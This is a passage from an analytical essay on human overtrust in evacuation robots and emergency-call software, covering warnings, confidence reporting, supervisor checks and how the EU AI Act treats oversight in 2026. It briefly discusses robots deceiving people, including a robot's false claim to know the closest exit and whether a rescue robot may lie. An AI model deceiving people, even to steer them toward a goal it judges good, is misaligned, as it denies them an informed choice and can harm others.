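General warnings seem to do little. The drone robot introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decisions were theirs, but they still reversed most of the answers it disputed. A warning about the particular case is more useful. If a robot says "The left stairs were clear two minutes ago," people learn what the robot observed and that the stairs may no longer be clear.

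A machine can also state its confidence as a number, but this helps only if the number is accurate. If the random robot had reported 90 per cent confidence, it would probably have done more damage. Even an accurate number would not make an unsure person an independent check on the machine. Someone who is 49 per cent sure of her own answer should follow a machine that accurately reports 60 per cent confidence, and she will then repeat its mistakes.

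Explanations can increase overtrust, as when a robot's false claim to know the closest exit doubled the number of people who followed it. An explanation can act as a safeguard only if it mentions something the listener can check, such as smoke on the left stairs, rather than the robot's knowledge of the building.

A machine that detects its own failure should signal it clearly and stop. Auto GCAS, for example, switches itself off when it cannot verify a critical sensor reading. Announcing the failure without stopping may not be enough. In the small follow-up groups of the 2016 fire experiment, most people followed a robot that had visibly failed, even in one group where an experimenter had told them it was broken. How a robot admits a mistake also matters. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot made an error and reacted to it with a humanlike face and voice. People found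 it more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no error. A guide robot that has lost its way should therefore lower its arms and turn off its lights, rather than apologise in a humanlike way and keep pointing.

This remedy covers only the failures a robot can detect. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner gives the example of a robot that leads people to an exit that no longer exists. If the only fault is an old map, the robot detects no failure that it could announce.

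### Asking for the person's judgement first

Psychologists have tried to make people think before they defer to a machine, using "cognitive forcing functions." A person might have to consider the question before seeing the machine's advice, or might see the advice only on request. Holbrook and colleagues report that such measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals in a study by Buçinca and others, and suggest trying them on life-or-death decisions.

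Their own experiments give some reason for doubt. Every participant gave an answer and rated their confidence in it before the robot spoke, yet most changed their answer when it disagreed. People might have deferred even more if they had heard the robot first, which the experiments did not test. But a first answer offers limited protection if the same person can change it a moment later.

The rate at which call-takers and software disagree may be more useful to a supervisor than to a call-taker. Suppose call-takers at an emergency centre classify each call before the software does, and are right 72 per cent of the time. Software that is right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with them on about 324 calls in 1,000. If the software broke and began to answer at random, it would disagree on about 500. No call-taker could notice the change after a dozen calls, but a supervisor would almost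 certainly notice it across 1,000, provided that the centre had recorded the call-takers' first answers before anyone changed them.

The calculation assumes that the software and the call-takers make their mistakes on different calls. Both may struggle with the same muffled callers, so the supervisor should compare the disagreement rate against the software's past record. This method would also miss a fault that affected only a few rare kinds of call. For those, the centre could deliberately insert faulty proposals to see who catches them, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends. Answering first takes a few seconds, which matters when someone has stopped breathing, so the centre could collect first answers only for a sample of calls.

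It would be impractical to stop an evacuee in a smoky corridor and ask for an independent judgement, so somebody else has to watch the robot. Wagner suggests that an emergency operator or firefighter could see through its cameras and take control of it. He also warns that they may overtrust the robots too. They may hurry less if they assume the robots are getting everyone out, or they may watch the injured people a camera has picked out and miss the fire behind them. A remote supervisor therefore needs information that does not come from the robot, such as smoke-detector readings and calls from people inside.

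Building managers could also include machine faults in fire drills, for example by having a robot point to a locked door. The evidence for this is indirect. In the virtual experiments, many people stopped using a robot after seeing it make one mistake, but seeing a mistake made no difference in the main 2016 study. Drills could also teach people to ignore the robot altogether, which would make it useless in a fire. Staff would need to see it give both right and wrong directions and practise telling them apart, for instance by looking for an exit sign where it points. Wagner thinks evacuation robots will need testing every year, like other emergency equipment, and a building could test people's responses on the same day.

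### A commanding robot that must do no harm

Wagner's article sets out five principles for evacuation robots. The robots should do no harm, communicate with as diverse a population as possible, be authoritative, attract attention but keep interactions short, and get as many people out as quickly as the situation demands.

Wagner's first principle is that a robot must not direct people towards danger by mistake. No developer can rule that out completely, and Wagner asks only for a reasonable guarantee. When the robot makes a mistake, an evacuee may be the last person able to catch it. Two of his other principles make this harder, because a commanding manner gives evacuees a reason to obey and short interactions leave them no chance to ask questions.

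Wagner acknowledges overtrust in the same article, writing that people may follow a broken or lost robot and that some may put off leaving until a robot arrives. He also hopes for robots that explain why people should leave, watch how they react and rephrase the explanation if necessary. Such robots would probably have to give the lengthy explanations that he advises against.

The reply to this criticism is that delay also kills. Wagner points out that in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. Unlike a siren, a robot can speak directly to someone who is still working, and it will be more persuasive if it sounds authoritative. But an authoritative voice can also cause delay. Wagner also notes that on 11 September 2001, people were told over the loudspeakers to return to their desks.

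Some invented numbers show how strong the reply is. Suppose 100 people are in a burning building. Those who stay have a 10 per cent chance of dying, and those who follow a wrong direction have a 20 per cent chance. A commanding robot gets 95 people to leave, but none of them questions its directions. A polite robot gets only 70 to leave, but half of them would notice a wrong direction and get out another way. A mixed design orders people to leave but gives a reason for the route that they can check, so 95 leave and half would notice a mistake.

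| Robot | Expected deaths if it is wrong in 1 fire in 10 | Expected deaths if it is wrong in 3 fires in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| Polite | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Mixed | 1.45 | 3.35 |

With these numbers, the commanding robot saves more people than the polite one unless it is wrong in more than about one fire in five. Wagner's argument for giving robots authority therefore holds if the robot is reliable, which developers would have to show.

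The mixed design does best because "leave now" is rarely a bad order in a fire, but "go left" can be fatal. In a shooting, when Wagner would have robots tell people to shelter, even "leave now" may be wrong. But the design depends on people questioning the second order after they have just obeyed the first, which would have to be tested in an experiment.

Wagner would also limit where and how robots are used. He would begin with simple machines that move to a fixed point nearby and direct people from there. A chain of such robots suits an open sports ground better than a hotel with short, winding corridors, where guests may be unable to see the next robot. These limits guard against overtrust better than a warning label does, because they don't depend on people being vigilant.

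### What European law requires at the end of 2026

The AI Act, which came into force in 2024, deals with both manipulation and overtrust. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

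The Act therefore does not forbid a rescue robot from lying. A lie that gets a man out of a burning building may cause no significant harm, but one that keeps rescuers from finding his wife could kill her, and the Act also counts harm to people other than the person deceived. Whether such a robot is legal would depend on how often its lies cause such harm, and the experiments on deceptive robots do not provide that figure.

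Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, a legal category with stricter duties, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is the weakest of these. Participants in the drone task knew that the robot was fallible and that they could disregard it, but they mostly deferred to it. To find out whether oversight is effective, a maker would have to measure how often overseers catch wrong answers.

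Under the Act, software is high-risk if it classifies emergency calls, sends out emergency services or triages patients in emergency care. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this category broadly enough to include software that listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency, even though a person makes the decision. They exclude software that only transcribes callers who are "panicked or unable to communicate", and general forecasts of where a wildfire may spread. A modern SPEEDI that only predicted radiation drift would therefore probably be excluded too.

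The draft is less cautious about human confirmation elsewhere. It exempts a system that helps decide in advance where to station firefighters. The stated reasons are that the system's work is preparatory and that analysts and the commander will evaluate and confirm the result. If they confirm whatever the system proposes, the exemption depends on a check that does not work. The Commission could ask for evidence that the analysts sometimes reject the system's proposals.

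Most of these duties do not yet apply. The oversight duties for emergency-call software were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to improve staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 |
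| High-risk duties, including Article 14, for emergency-call software and other listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

An emergency centre can therefore use triage software in December 2026 without meeting Article 14. Software already on the market when the duties start can stay as it is unless its maker significantly changes the design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 4 already applies, but the amended version only requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, not to guarantee a particular level of it.

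### When the overseer is an evacuee

These rules fit guide robots badly. The listing for emergencies covers software that handles emergency calls or dispatches emergency services. A shopping centre's own robot that shows customers the way out does neither. The European Commission's draft counts organisations that provide evacuations as possible emergency services, so software that decided where to send their teams would be high-risk. The draft's examples include rescue robots only as a source of data for a commander.

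The robot could still be high-risk as a product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for this. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an outside assessment. The program that chooses the robot's route would probably count as a safety component, since its failure could send people into smoke. Whether the robot needs an outside assessment depends on machinery law and how its maker builds it.

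Even if the robot met both conditions, Article 14 would not apply to it directly. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into a group of products regulated by their own laws, and requires the Commission to write equivalent protections into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. There will be a gap until the new rules apply. The Machinery Regulation itself does not replace an older directive until 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP, a French workplace-risk body.

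The move may also have the unintended effect of exempting some guide robots from the Act's ban on harmful manipulation after August 2028. For high-risk AI in this group of products, the amended Act applies only a short list of its articles, and Article 5, which contains the ban, is not on the list. At the end of 2026 the ban probably covers guide robots, because the rules that would classify them as high-risk have not yet taken effect. A court might well reject such a literal reading of the Act, since the stated purpose of the change was to avoid overlapping rules for machinery, not to permit manipulation.

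Suppose the Commission copies the wording of Article 14 into machinery law, and a woman meets a shopping centre's robot for the first time in a smoky corridor. She can disregard it by walking the other way, so she formally has the power the article requires. But she has had no training, doesn't know the robot's limits, and has perhaps ten seconds to decide. Article 4 would not help her, because it covers the staff who operate the system and not the people they use it on. Participants in the 2016 experiment could also have walked away, but nobody in the main study did.

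Evacuees should not have a button that stops the robot, because one mistaken person could switch it off while it was correctly guiding everyone behind them. The button should go to a trained fire warden or to control room staff who can monitor the smoke detectors and know which exits are open. Evacuees need a direction they can check and an exit sign they can still see.

Fires also cut cables, so the control room may lose contact with the robot during an evacuation. The designer has to decide whether the robot should then keep pointing unsupervised or switch off. If its own sensors can still confirm that the route is clear, it should probably continue. If they can't, switching off would at least give people a reason to look for the exit signs.
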